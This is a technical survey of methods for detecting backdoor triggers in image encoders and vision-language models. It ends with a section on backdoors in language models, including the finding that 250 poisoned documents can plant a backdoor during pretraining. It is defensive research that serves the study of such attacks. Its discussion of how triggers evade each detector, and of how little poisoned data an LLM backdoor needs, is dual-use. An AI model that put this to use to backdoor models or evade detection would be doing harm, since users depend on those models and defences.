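| BadCLIP | 72.1 | 27.9 | 55.1 | 28.0 | ViT-B/32, ImageNet |
| BadVision | not tested | not tested | 7.0 | 29.7 | ViT-L, everyday scenes |

These are different experiments. Hou and colleagues used ResNet-18 for BadEncoder and DRUPE, and ViT-B/16 for BadCLIP, and seem to have tested the ResNet encoders on CIFAR-10 images. The share of triggered images also differed and was 5% in the rerun.

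The choice of threshold can't explain the gap on BadEncoder and DRUPE, because the rerun both caught fewer triggered inputs and raised more false alarms. BadEncoder gives the closest comparison, since both tests used the same type of encoder and the same auxiliary dataset. The most obvious difference is the test images. STL-10 has most of CIFAR-10's classes but no house numbers, so the decoder probably had more trouble redrawing clean images in the rerun.

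Without a defence, the DRUPE attack succeeded on 83.1% of triggered images, compared with at least 96.3% in Hou and colleagues' experiments. When the backdoor fails on an image, the image's embedding may be nearly normal, so DeDe may not flag it. Some of the misses were therefore harmless, but 19.8% of the triggered images both escaped detection and produced the attacker's label.

DeDe failed on BadVision. It caught 7 of 100 triggered images while flagging almost 30% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of the images. That would explain the false alarms, but not why triggered images had lower errors than clean ones. The decoder may have produced a similar blur for every triggered image, and a blur can have a smaller squared error than a detailed reconstruction with its details in the wrong places.

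In the rerun, with false alarms counted as errors, accuracy on clean house numbers fell from 79.1% to 64.0%. Hou and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, even for BadCLIP, where DeDe flagged at least 14.9% of clean images. They must have left those images out of the calculation.

A second rerun of DeDe is harder to reconcile with the original results. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged images that are really triggered. The paper's figures suggest that half of the images were triggered, in which case random guessing would score about 0.5. DeDe scored between 0.46 and 0.73 on seven attacks, and only 0.59 on the patch attack on CLIP, where Hou and colleagues report perfect detection.

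They attribute the poor results to image size, saying that they used images of 224 by 224 pixels and the original DeDe paper used 64 by 64. But the DeDe paper gives 32 by 32 for the contrastive encoders and 224 by 224 for CLIP. Image size may explain the poor results on BadEncoder, CTRL and DRUPE, but it can't explain those on CLIP. The two groups also used different versions of CLIP and implemented the attack separately, but neither difference obviously explains a drop from perfect detection to near chance.

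*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, in which DeDe had an average AUC of 0.78 on seven attacks on image-only encoders and 0.69 on two attacks on CLIP. It also reports that DeDe made attacks less successful only by losing most of the accuracy on clean images. All three reruns come from papers that present a rival detector, and the last two share several authors, so the reruns aren't fully independent. Still, DeDe did worse in all three than in its original tests.

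### Comparing content instead of pixels

Chen, Gui and colleagues see two weaknesses in DeDe's design. One is that the visible patches can help the decoder redraw the picture without relying on the embedding. In their experiment with small traffic-sign images, smaller triggers left more of the original picture intact, so the reconstructions improved and triggered images became harder to tell from clean ones. With a trigger size of 4 pixels, the AUC fell to 0.824, although the attack still worked 96% of the time.

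The other weakness is the pixel-by-pixel comparison. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles have very different pixels, so a reconstruction can show the right subject and still have a large error.

DEFUSE therefore uses no visible patches and doesn't try to match pixels. It starts from Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that already knows what natural pictures look like, and fine-tunes parts of it to generate an image from an embedding alone. A second public encoder, DINOv2, then compares the original x with the generated image x̂:

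s(x) = cosine similarity of φ(x) and φ(x̂), where φ is DINOv2

A low score suggests that the input contains a trigger. For the triggered cat, the generator would produce an aeroplane, and DINOv2 would give the two images dissimilar embeddings.

Changing only the comparison, from pixel errors to DINOv2, raised DEFUSE's AUC from 0.735 to 0.997 for the patch attack on CLIP, from 0.605 to 0.902 for CTRL, and from 0.689 to 0.931 for BadEncoder. In the test where DeDe scored between 0.46 and 0.73, DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96.

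The results were weaker when only 1% of the images were triggered and each detector could remove at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE caught 92.6% of triggered images for the patch on CLIP and 73.4% for BadCLIP, but only 39.4% for BadEncoder. DeDe caught 9.3% to 16.0% across four attacks, while removing images at random would have caught about 10%.

The Platonic Defense runs each auxiliary picture through the suspect encoder and two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A small network then learns to tell whether embeddings come from the same picture. If a picture of a cat contains the trigger, the trusted encoders place it among the cats but the suspect encoder places it among the aeroplanes, so the embeddings don't match. Chen, Dong and colleagues trained this network on ImageNet pictures that the attacker hadn't used, and report an average AUC of 0.94 on image-only encoders and 0.95 on CLIP.

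Both methods replace the missing pretraining data with models the user must trust. A user who trusts DINOv2 could often use it instead of the suspect encoder. This substitution is less practical if the software needs the link between images and text that CLIP provides, or if a vision-language model already depends on the suspect encoder.

### Which mismatch does the harm?

Huang and colleagues write that DeDe's effectiveness depends heavily on how similar the auxiliary data is to the encoder's training data. They didn't vary the auxiliary data, so their experiments don't test this.

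DeDe's design suggests that the auxiliary pictures' similarity to the incoming pictures matters more than their similarity to the pretraining data. The decoder learns to reconstruct pictures only from the parts of the representation space that the auxiliary pictures occupy. If they include no X-rays, it will reconstruct a clean X-ray badly, and the high error will cause a false alarm. Leaving out aeroplanes does less harm when a trigger gives a cat picture an aeroplane's embedding. The decoder can't reconstruct an aeroplane from that embedding, but it won't reconstruct the cat either, so the error is still high. The pretraining data matters indirectly, because an encoder may give uninformative embeddings for subjects it never learned about.

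A mismatch can also make the threshold unreliable, because the threshold is based on errors on the auxiliary pictures. Chen, Gui and colleagues measured pixel errors on 150,000 pictures from CC3M, using their own generator. Simple properties such as contrast and texture explained about half of the variation in those errors. If a user's photographs are busier than the auxiliary pictures, many will probably have errors above the threshold even without a trigger.

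There is little direct evidence. Hou and colleagues compared STL-10 with related data in ten pairs of tests, including those with 1% triggered images. AUC was higher with STL-10 in three pairs, lower in five and tied in two. Huang and colleagues tested a much wider mismatch when they reran DeDe, training it on STL-10 and testing it on house numbers and traffic signs. DeDe did worse than in the original tests but didn't fail completely, whereas ASSET did when its base set was traffic signs. It isn't clear how much of DeDe's drop the mismatch caused, because there was no comparison run on matching auxiliary data.

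Chen, Gui and colleagues also tested DEFUSE with a wide mismatch. They trained it on ImageNet and then applied it to medical and aerial pictures:

| Test images | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 87 | 17 | 0.90 |
| Skin lesions | 97 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Aerial scenes (AID) | 80 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Aerial scenes (NWPU-RESISC45) | 89 | 10 | 0.95 |

Detection still works well, but it raises many false alarms on the X-rays. The encoder was probably CLIP with the patch backdoor, the paper's default, on which DEFUSE reached an AUC of 0.997 with ImageNet pictures. If so, the AUC was 0.02 to 0.10 lower with the mismatch. The researchers didn't train a detector on X-rays for comparison, so some of the drop may come from X-rays being harder to redraw, even for a detector trained on them. DeDe would probably lose more, because its decoder learned about pictures only from the auxiliary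 dataset.

Poison seems to do less harm in the auxiliary data than in ASSET's base set, where ten poisoned images among 1,000 ruined detection. Chen, Gui and colleagues added up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3.3% of DEFUSE's training data, with little effect. They suggest that what the generator has already learned about natural pictures prevents it from learning to draw a cat from an aeroplane's embedding.

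### Setting a threshold with clean data

A user can choose a threshold without any triggered inputs by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. *IDEA* (2026) does this in a backdoor detector for GUI agents, which are AI systems that operate apps through their screens. It first computes suspicion scores for n clean steps. If the acceptable false positive rate is α, the threshold is the score in position

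⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 clean steps and α = 5%, it is the 951st lowest score. About 5% of later clean steps should then score higher, provided they resemble the first 1,000.

To check this last condition, *IDEA* divides the clean data by app, so that fitting the detector, setting the threshold and measuring false alarms each use different apps. A random split would put steps from the same app in every group, which would hide the effect of an unfamiliar app.

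The same procedure would work with DeDe. In the original balanced test with STL-10, DeDe would have caught at least 97.2% of BadEncoder images at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, because it caught that share with only 2.8% false alarms. It would have caught at most 72.1% of BadCLIP images. But the user would need clean pictures of the kind their software normally receives, so STL-10 wouldn't be suitable for this step if the software sorts X-rays.

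### Filters for world models

Some filters use clean reference data without training a decoder. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them on world models, which are learned simulators for robots and similar systems. A world model turns a camera frame into an internal state and predicts how each possible action would change that state. A controller uses these predictions to choose actions, so a backdoor in a downloaded world model can make the controller choose the attacker's action.

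Their filter adapts an older method called STRIP. It blends the incoming frame in equal parts with each of eight clean frames and lets the controller plan an action for each blend. The blends of a clean frame show different scenes and usually lead to different actions. A strong trigger survives the blending, so the actions stay similar. The suspicion score is the average cosine similarity between the planned first actions aᵢ, over all pairs of the K = 8 blends:

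score = (1 / (K(K − 1))) Σ cos(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

The AUC was 1.00 for a red patch but only 0.72 for noise added across the whole frame, because blending weakened the noise too much. Riaño and colleagues then compared the internal states of the blends instead of the planned actions, which raised the AUC for noise to 1.00. Comparing internal states also takes less computation, since the controller doesn't have to make a separate plan for each blend.

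This result depended on the backdoor's design, which gave every triggered frame nearly the same internal state, even after blending. Another version was trained to give blended triggers ordinary internal states while still responding to the undiluted trigger. With that version, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance, and the attack still took control in 96% of triggered episodes.

The clean frames probably came from the same simulated tasks as the inputs, so these tests don't show whether frames from elsewhere would work. For a robot, clean frames would be fairly easy to record on site.

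An alarm is also harder to act on in a robot controller than in an image classifier, which can refuse to label a suspicious picture. The controller has to choose some action at every step. It could compare the predicted next state with the next camera image, but by then the robot has already carried out the first affected action. Riaño and colleagues conclude that the controller needs a safe fallback until new observations arrive.

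## Can a single input be judged with nothing but the model?

DeDe and the filters for world models compare each input with clean data, which the user has to find. Other methods compare the input image with altered copies of itself, by running the copies through the suspect model and checking how its answer changes. A trigger overrides the rest of the image, so the model's answer for a triggered image should be unusually stable under some alterations and unusually fragile under others.

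### Blending, brightening and corrupting

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the blending test that the world-model filter adapts. In its example, a model that classifies handwritten digits has a backdoor that makes it label any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The model's predictions varied when a clean 8 was blended with other digits, but it predicted 7 every time when the 8 carried the square. STRIP computes the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when the model gives one class all the probability and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Low average entropy across the blends suggests a trigger. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall on three sets of small images. The test assumes a single trigger that works on any picture.

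*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at the maximum, and counts how many of the five brightened copies keep the label the model gave the original. Clean images usually lose their label as they wash out, while triggered ones tend to keep the attacker's. Without clean data, the average AUC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.928. Using 100 clean images per class to correct for classes that withstand brightening unusually well raised the average only to 0.933.

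This signal can mislead when the input is a clean black-and-white line drawing. Its black pixels have the value 0 and its white ones the maximum, so multiplying the values and capping them at the maximum changes nothing. All five copies are identical to the original, so the drawing gets the highest possible suspicion score.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, a method that damages a picture in 15 ways, such as adding noise, at five levels of severity. TeCo records the level at which each kind of damage first changes the model's label, or 6 if the label never changes, and flags inputs whose levels have a high standard deviation. For example, if four kinds of damage change a clean picture's label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 4, the standard deviation is 0.5. A trigger might fail at once under blur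 and noise but survive any change in brightness or contrast, giving levels of 1, 1, 6 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2.5. TeCo needs only the predicted label, but it may have to query the model 76 times for one picture.

### When the signal changes direction

Triggered images don't always react to damage in the same direction. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) divided images into patches and either dropped some at random or shuffled them all. It tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNets.

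Dropping nearly half of the content of clean CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images barely affected a vision transformer's accuracy, but dropping even a little made a patch trigger much less reliable. Shuffling patches ruined accuracy on clean images but only slightly reduced the attack success rate of triggers spread over the whole image. The PatchProcessing detector therefore looks for inputs whose labels change too often when patches are dropped or too rarely when patches are shuffled.

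These gaps were much smaller or absent in convolutional networks. When Huang and colleagues ran PatchProcessing against BadCLIP, it caught 83.0% of triggered images on a vision transformer, with a 26.8% false positive rate, and 63.1% on a ResNet-50, with a 31.8% false positive rate.

STRIP checks for a change in only one direction, which is a problem on CLIP. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and its own method on backdoored CLIP models that classify triggered images as "banana". The table gives the AUC for each attack and the average time per image, calculated from the paper's total for 50,000 images.

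| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.772 | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.930 |
| Blended | 0.111 | 0.692 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| ISSBA | 0.351 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.927 |
| BadCLIP | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.694 |
| Seconds per image | 0.304 | 0.011 | 0.765 | 0.004 |

An AUC of 0.111 is far worse than guessing. Blending probably weakens the faint overlay until it stops working, leaving a picture more cluttered than a clean blend. The model is then less certain about triggered images than about clean ones. Reversing STRIP's rule would give an AUC of 0.889, but a user would have to know that the trigger was an overlay.

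### Changing the text instead of the picture

BDetCLIP leaves the picture alone and changes the text that CLIP compares it with. For every class, a language model writes several accurate descriptions, such as the colour and fins of a goldfish. It also writes an irrelevant sentence, which the user appends to "a photo of a goldfish". The score is

Ω(x) = Σ [cos(x, Dⱼ) − cos(x, Rⱼ)], summed over all classes j

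where x stands for the picture's embedding, Dⱼ for the average embedding of the accurate descriptions and Rⱼ for the embedding of the text with the irrelevant sentence. The similarity of a clean picture changes a good deal between the two kinds of text. A triggered picture's embedding carries less of the meaning that the descriptions refer to, so the difference is smaller and a low Ω suggests a trigger.

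GPT-4 wrote the texts for 101 kinds of food in about 17 minutes for $2.50, and the user needs to do this only once. However, the wording of the texts affects detection. In one test, allowing irrelevant sentences of up to 30 words instead of 10 lowered the AUC on the blended attack from 0.887 to 0.644.

BDetCLIP did much worse on BadCLIP, with an AUC of 0.694. It also works only on encoders that have a matching text encoder, so it can't check the ordinary contrastive encoders used in most of DeDe's tests.

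As in *IDEA*, Niu and colleagues use clean data to set the threshold for Ω, taking the lowest score in a small set of clean pictures. They say thresholds for SCALE-UP and TeCo are usually set from clean pictures too. Those two methods can compute a score without clean data, but the user then has little basis for deciding which scores are too high.

### Repainting one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to find the trigger and remove it. Their method, TRIM, works with a classifier that returns only labels:

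1. A segmentation model, SAM, divides the picture into regions.
2. TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since it is probably the main subject or the background.
3. An inpainting program removes each remaining region in turn and fills the gap with plausible content.
4. If the label changes, TRIM marks that region as suspicious.
5. It repaints all suspicious regions together and classifies the result.

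Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet-10, which has larger images, the average attack success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. One of the five ImageNet-10 attacks had an initial success rate of only 10.5%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Excluding that attack, the average fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

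The triggers in these main tests, including those of the blended attack, measured 3 by 3 pixels, so the results are weak evidence about an overlay that covers the whole picture. TRIM was weakest against triggers that a program generates separately for each image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. If a picture contains two triggers and either one is enough to produce the attacker's label, TRIM can also miss both, because removing only one doesn't change the label.

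TRIM would also mistake a small bird in a clean photograph of a large sky for a trigger and paint over it, because the bird covers less than a quarter of the picture and removing it changes the label. The reported false positive rates, between 2.9% and 6.2%, suggest that such pictures were uncommon in the test sets, but a user who sorts wildlife photographs might see many more.

TRIM also stores its results for regions it has already checked and reuses them for similar ones. After 1,000 ImageNet-10 pictures, it had to repaint only 28% of new regions. This saves time, because the best inpainting program took 5.87 seconds per repaint, but the result for a picture can then depend on the pictures that came before it.

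The table lists what each of the six methods needs besides the input and the suspect model.

| Method | What it reads from the model | Clean pictures | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Yes, for blending (64 in the CLIP tests) | None |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | Optional for the score, usual for the threshold | None |
| TeCo | Labels | Usual for the threshold | None |
| PatchProcessing | Labels | Yes | None |
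| BDetCLIP | Image and text embeddings | Yes, for the threshold | A language model, used once |
| TRIM | Labels | No | SAM, a ResNet-18 and an inpainting program |

Five of the six methods need class labels or class probabilities, so they can't work with an encoder alone. They are also harder to apply to a vision-language model that outputs whole sentences, and PatchProcessing detected only 41% of BadVision's triggered images in such a model.

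### Sliding a mask over the picture

Embeddings make it possible to check an input before any classifier exists. *TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) slides a square mask across the picture and computes the cosine similarity between the embedding of each masked copy and that of the original. In the paper's example, the similarity was mostly above 0.9 while the trigger stayed visible, but usually dropped below 0.7 once the mask hid a quarter of the trigger. A triggered picture should therefore give two groups of similarities, and a clean picture only one.

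TrojanDec counts the groups by splitting the similarities into two clusters with k-means, the algorithm that activation clustering also uses, and then applying the gap statistic. This statistic compares how tightly the similarities fit into one or two clusters with how tightly random, evenly spread values would. TrojanDec needs no clean pictures, and it uses a second model, an image generator, only if the user wants to restore the picture after an alarm.

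On encoders with the BadEncoder backdoor, TrojanDec missed at most 1.12% of triggered images and wrongly flagged at most 1.02% of clean ones. On a backdoored CLIP encoder, it missed at most 1.16% and wrongly flagged at most 1.65%. On encoders without a backdoor, its false alarm rate was between 0.04% and 1.11%. This last result matters to users because most of the encoders they download are probably clean.

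TrojanDec assumes that the trigger is a patch, and the user has to choose the size of the mask. If the mask is too large, it hides part of the trigger at every position. All the similarities are low and form a single group, so the detector misses the trigger. Liu, Wang and Jia used a mask 15 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide, which covered 22% of the image, and a mask 150 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, which covered 45%.

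### How BackdoorIDS works

BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues released in March 2026, also masks the input and compares embeddings, but it is meant to find triggers spread over the whole image as well as patches. It hides more and more of the image instead of moving one mask around. While the trigger works, it almost entirely determines the embedding, so the embedding barely changes. Once the masks have damaged the trigger enough, the encoder starts responding to what remains of the original image, and the embedding changes abruptly. The embedding of a clean image is supposed to change gradually from the start.

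The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches.
2. Mask the patches one after another in random order, keeping a copy of the picture at every stage. The first copy has no mask.
3. Keep the first three quarters of the sequence, about 192 copies, and compute their embeddings. Near the end of the full sequence so little is visible that even clean pictures show large jumps.
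4. Compute P, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the first five embeddings, over all ten pairs.
5. Multiply P by a scaling factor s to get a radius.
6. Cluster the embeddings with DBSCAN, using that radius, and raise an alarm if there is more than one cluster.

DBSCAN, unlike k-means, doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It starts a cluster at any point that has at least five points within the radius, counting itself. The cluster then spreads through every member that also has at least five points within the radius. Points that no cluster reaches are called noise.

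BackdoorIDS sets its radius by measuring how much the embedding normally moves across the first few copies of the picture being tested. Other detectors need clean pictures to measure this.

### One clean and one triggered picture

The following distances are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple they add up as if the embeddings lay along a line.

Suppose each new mask moves a clean picture's embedding by 0.002. Distances among the first five embeddings range from 0.002 between neighbours to 0.008 between the first and last, and the average over the ten pairs is P = 0.004. With s = 5, DBSCAN's radius is s × P = 0.02. Each embedding has at least ten others within that radius, so DBSCAN puts the whole sequence in one cluster, even though its two ends are 0.38 apart, and BackdoorIDS classifies the picture as clean.

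Suppose a triggered picture's embedding moves by only 0.0001 per mask. P is 0.0002 and the radius is 0.001. After 100 copies the trigger fails, the embedding jumps by 0.4, and from then on it moves by 0.002 per mask, as the clean picture's does. The first 100 embeddings form a cluster. The remaining 92 are 0.002 apart, twice the radius, so none has a neighbour within it and all 92 are noise.

Whether BackdoorIDS catches this picture depends on how the program counts noise points. The published algorithm counts the distinct labels that DBSCAN returns. In scikit-learn, the usual library for this, all noise points share the label −1, so the program would find two labels and flag the picture. A program that ignored noise would find only one cluster and let the triggered picture through. With s = 50, both programs would flag it, because the radius grows to 0.01 and the last 92 embeddings form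 a second cluster.

Counting noise can cause false alarms. Among the first five embeddings, at least one has an average distance to the other four of no more than P, so none of those four can be further than 4P from it. When s is 5 or more, all four lie within the radius, so the start of the sequence always produces a cluster. A single later embedding outside this cluster is then enough to raise an alarm, and a clean picture has more than 180 chances to produce one. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their false alarms come from noise alone.

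### Results in five settings

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS in the same five settings they used to rerun DeDe. The rates are percentages, and the times are per image on an RTX 4090 graphics processor.

| Attack and encoder | TPR | FPR | Seconds, BackdoorIDS | Seconds, PatchProcessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.78 | 17.38 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.75 | 19.18 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
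| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 | 0.219 | 0.932 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.84 | 25.76 | 0.201 | 0.883 |
| BadVision, ViT-L | 97.00 | 23.78 | 3.225 | 15.113 |

BackdoorIDS caught more triggered images than PatchProcessing and DeDe in all five settings. It also raised fewer false alarms than either, except against BadCLIP on ResNet-50, where DeDe flagged 25.3% of clean images.

The result on BadVision is the most impressive, since DeDe caught only 7 of the same 100 triggered images. With only 100 images, the true detection rate could plausibly be a few points lower. BadVision was also the only attack tested with a trigger covering the whole image. The tests did not include CTRL or the ordinary blended attack.

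BackdoorIDS has a high false positive rate. It flagged between a sixth and more than a quarter of clean images, while TrojanDec flagged about 1%. One test of each method is similar enough to compare. Both used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadEncoder backdoor, a trigger of 10 by 10 pixels, and photographs of house numbers as inputs. TrojanDec missed 0.00% of the triggered images and flagged 0.11% of the clean ones, while BackdoorIDS missed 4.22% and flagged 17.38%. The triggers had different patterns, and nobody seems to have run the two methods side by side, but TrojanDec, the older method, looks better for someone who is mainly worried about patch triggers.

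The running times are low because the graphics processor handles the masked copies in parallel. For BadVision, the 3.2 seconds are added to the 9.9 seconds that the vision-language model takes to answer. A user who sends pictures to a remote encoder would pay for about 192 queries per picture.

### Noise, compression and the masking order

Photos are often noisy or compressed, so Huang and colleagues repeated two of the tests with damaged images. Adding random noise slowly raised the false positive rate in the BadEncoder test, where the images are only 32 pixels wide, but had almost no effect in the BadCLIP test on the vision transformer.

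JPEG compression had the opposite pattern. At a quality setting of 20 out of 100, detection of BadEncoder became slightly worse, but the attack didn't succeed more often, which suggests that the compression had disabled some of the triggers. Detection of BadCLIP held up down to a quality of about 40 and then failed completely, which the paper attributes to the loss of fine detail in the larger images. The paper doesn't mention whether the BadCLIP trigger still worked at those settings. If it did, heavy compression would be an easy way to evade the detector; otherwise, the missed images were harmless.

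The order of masking is random, so they also tried ten different orders. In both tests the true positive rate varied by less than two percentage points and the false positive rate by about half a point. These rates are averages over thousands of images, so the images that raise an alarm could change from one order to another even though the rates barely do. If the false alarms fall on different clean images each time, a user could remove many of them by running the check three times and taking the majority verdict, but this won't help if they always fall on the same images.

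### How zero-shot is it?

BackdoorIDS needs no data when it is used, but someone must first choose its radius multiplier, s. Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for the two small ResNets and to 50 for CLIP and for LLaVA-1.5, the vision-language model in the BadVision test. They say the larger multiplier is needed because the outputs of encoders trained on very large datasets change less when the first few patches are removed, even for clean images. They found these values by experiment, using test images they already knew to be clean or triggered.

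A user whose encoder falls between these groups, such as one trained on a million photographs, has no rule for choosing s. Setting s too small causes false alarms, while setting it too large merges the embeddings before and after the jump. The paper reports that as s grows, the false positive rate drops sharply at first while the true positive rate declines only slightly. It recommends a large s when the user knows nothing about the attack, which is sensible, but the user still has to choose a specific value.

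Clean images would settle the question, as they do for DeDe's threshold, but the method would then no longer be zero-shot. A log of ordinary inputs might be enough, even if the user doesn't know which ones are clean. If triggered images are very rare, nearly every flagged input in the log is a false positive, so the share of inputs flagged is a good estimate of the false positive rate.

Other settings matter too, although Huang and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to them. The table shows the rates, in percent, that they got with a coarser grid.

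| Grid | TPR, BadEncoder | FPR, BadEncoder | TPR, BadCLIP on ViT | FPR, BadCLIP on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 95.78 | 17.38 | 95.84 | 25.76 |
| 8 × 8 | 91.26 | 12.74 | 86.40 | 6.67 |

Against BadCLIP, the coarser grid removed about three quarters of the false alarms but missed about three times as many triggered images. Many users would prefer that tradeoff. The coarser grid would also need about 48 masked copies instead of 192.

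Increasing k, the number of initial embeddings that determine the radius, has a similar effect. For a picture whose embeddings drift evenly, the average distance between two of the first k embeddings is (k + 1)/3 steps, so going from 5 to 20 makes the radius 3.5 times as large. With a large k, the paper reports a false positive rate close to zero and a true positive rate still well above those of the other methods. It doesn't explain why the default is 5.

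### Clean pictures that jump

The image of a bird in a large sky is a problem for BackdoorIDS as well as for TRIM. Suppose the bird occupies 25 of the 256 patches. The probability that the first four masks all miss it is about 66%. In that case P and the radius are tiny, because hiding empty sky hardly changes the embedding. When later masks start to cover the bird, the embedding moves by much more than the radius, and BackdoorIDS raises a false alarm.

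The white square in the BadEncoder test also covers 25 patches, so random masking hits the bird and the trigger equally often. The embedding should change gradually as the bird disappears but suddenly when the trigger fails. But the radius is so small that even moderate steps can break the chain of neighbours. Product photographs on white backgrounds, logos and scanned pages with a few words might all behave like the bird. Huang and colleagues don't say which kinds of clean pictures caused their false alarms, so this explanation is untested, though it fits the result with the coarser grid, where the first four masks cover 6% of the picture instead of 1.6% and are more likely to hit the subject.

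### Triggers that don't

BackdoorIDS can miss a fragile trigger. If the trigger stops working within the first four masks, the jump occurs among the embeddings that set the radius. P is then large, all later embeddings fall within the radius, and the method reports the image as clean.

Huang and colleagues estimate a chance of about 2% that a trigger is masked in the first five steps, but this assumes a trigger no larger than one patch. For the 25-patch square, the chance that at least one of the first four masks touches it is about 34%. The detector still caught 95.78% of images with this square, so the trigger must usually keep working when part of it is masked.

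BadCLIP's trigger is a smaller square in the middle of the picture. Four patches of the fine grid contain most of it, and the first four masks cover at least one of them about 6% of the time. The trigger also spans four patches on the coarse grid, but that grid has only 64 patches, so the chance rises to about 23%. This probably explains most of the extra misses in the table.

A very robust trigger creates the opposite problem. If it still works with three quarters of the image hidden, the embedding never jumps and there is only one cluster. A pattern that repeats across the whole image might do this, since any visible quarter would contain several copies. Covering the whole image isn't enough by itself, because BadVision's noise does that and still stopped working before the masking ended. For small patches, the risk comes from stopping the masking too soon. With half of the image masked,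 BadCLIP's four main patches are all still visible in about 6% of cases, which is consistent with the slight drop in detection that Huang and colleagues saw when they stopped there. With three quarters masked, this falls to 0.4%.

The sudden jump also depends on the trigger controlling nearly the whole embedding. BackdoorIDS had its lowest true positive rate against DRUPE, whose triggered embeddings resemble clean ones, partly because the trigger often had little effect on the images that BackdoorIDS missed. Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers tailored to each input, or built to withstand transformations, can evade detectors that work by altering the input. No published test has evaluated BackdoorIDS against either kind of trigger.

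## Do these methods work on language models?

Nearly all the results so far come from image models. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this changes what a trigger can be and how a defender can look for it.

The simplest text trigger is a rare word or a random string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists two less visible triggers, a writing style and a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) adds backdoors that respond to a topic, and others that need several trigger words at once, which makes accidental activation less likely. The trigger can also be ordinary context that a person reading the prompt would not find odd. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model.

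A backdoored image classifier gives one wrong label, but a backdoored language model may write insecure code that is different every time, so a test that looks for an unusually constant answer is less useful for language models.

An unknown trigger is also harder to search for in text than in images. Image scanners such as DECREE adjust a candidate pattern in small steps, but one word can't be gradually changed into another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers, far too many to try.

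It is unclear what should count as a backdoor in a language model. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that the phrase "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a normal model's output, much as a trigger would. They conclude that a defender has to know which harmful behaviour to look for. This problem rarely arises with image encoders, because a small white square should not make a model mistake a cat for an aeroplane.

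### ASSET on film reviews

Pan and colleagues ran one experiment on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the SST-2 dataset. They poisoned a tenth of the training sentences with the trigger "cf mn bb tq".

| Method | TPR | FPR | ASR after filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 100 | 3.77 | 10.3 | 91.6 |
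| Activation clustering | 79.8 | 18.1 | 68.4 | 90.3 |

The remaining attack success rate of 10.3% is probably due to ordinary classification errors rather than the backdoor. A classifier with 91.6% accuracy mislabels 8.4% of ordinary sentences, so it would give the attacker's label to some triggered sentences even without a backdoor.

Activation clustering did much better on film reviews in its original test, which used a different model and trigger. Pan and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining makes poisoned samples less distinct, an effect they also found in fine-tuned image models.

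The experiment is encouraging, but it tested an easy case, with two classes, a meaningless trigger and many poisoned examples. ASSET also needed the whole fine-tuning dataset.

### 250 documents

Poison in a language model's pretraining data can be much rarer than one example in ten. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, using poisoned documents that each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

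The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in smaller experiments, including one where the trigger made a model switch from English to German and one where it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. The 250-document result applies only to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

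The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the dataset had roughly 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. The lowest poisoning rate in the main ASSET tests was one image in 2,000.

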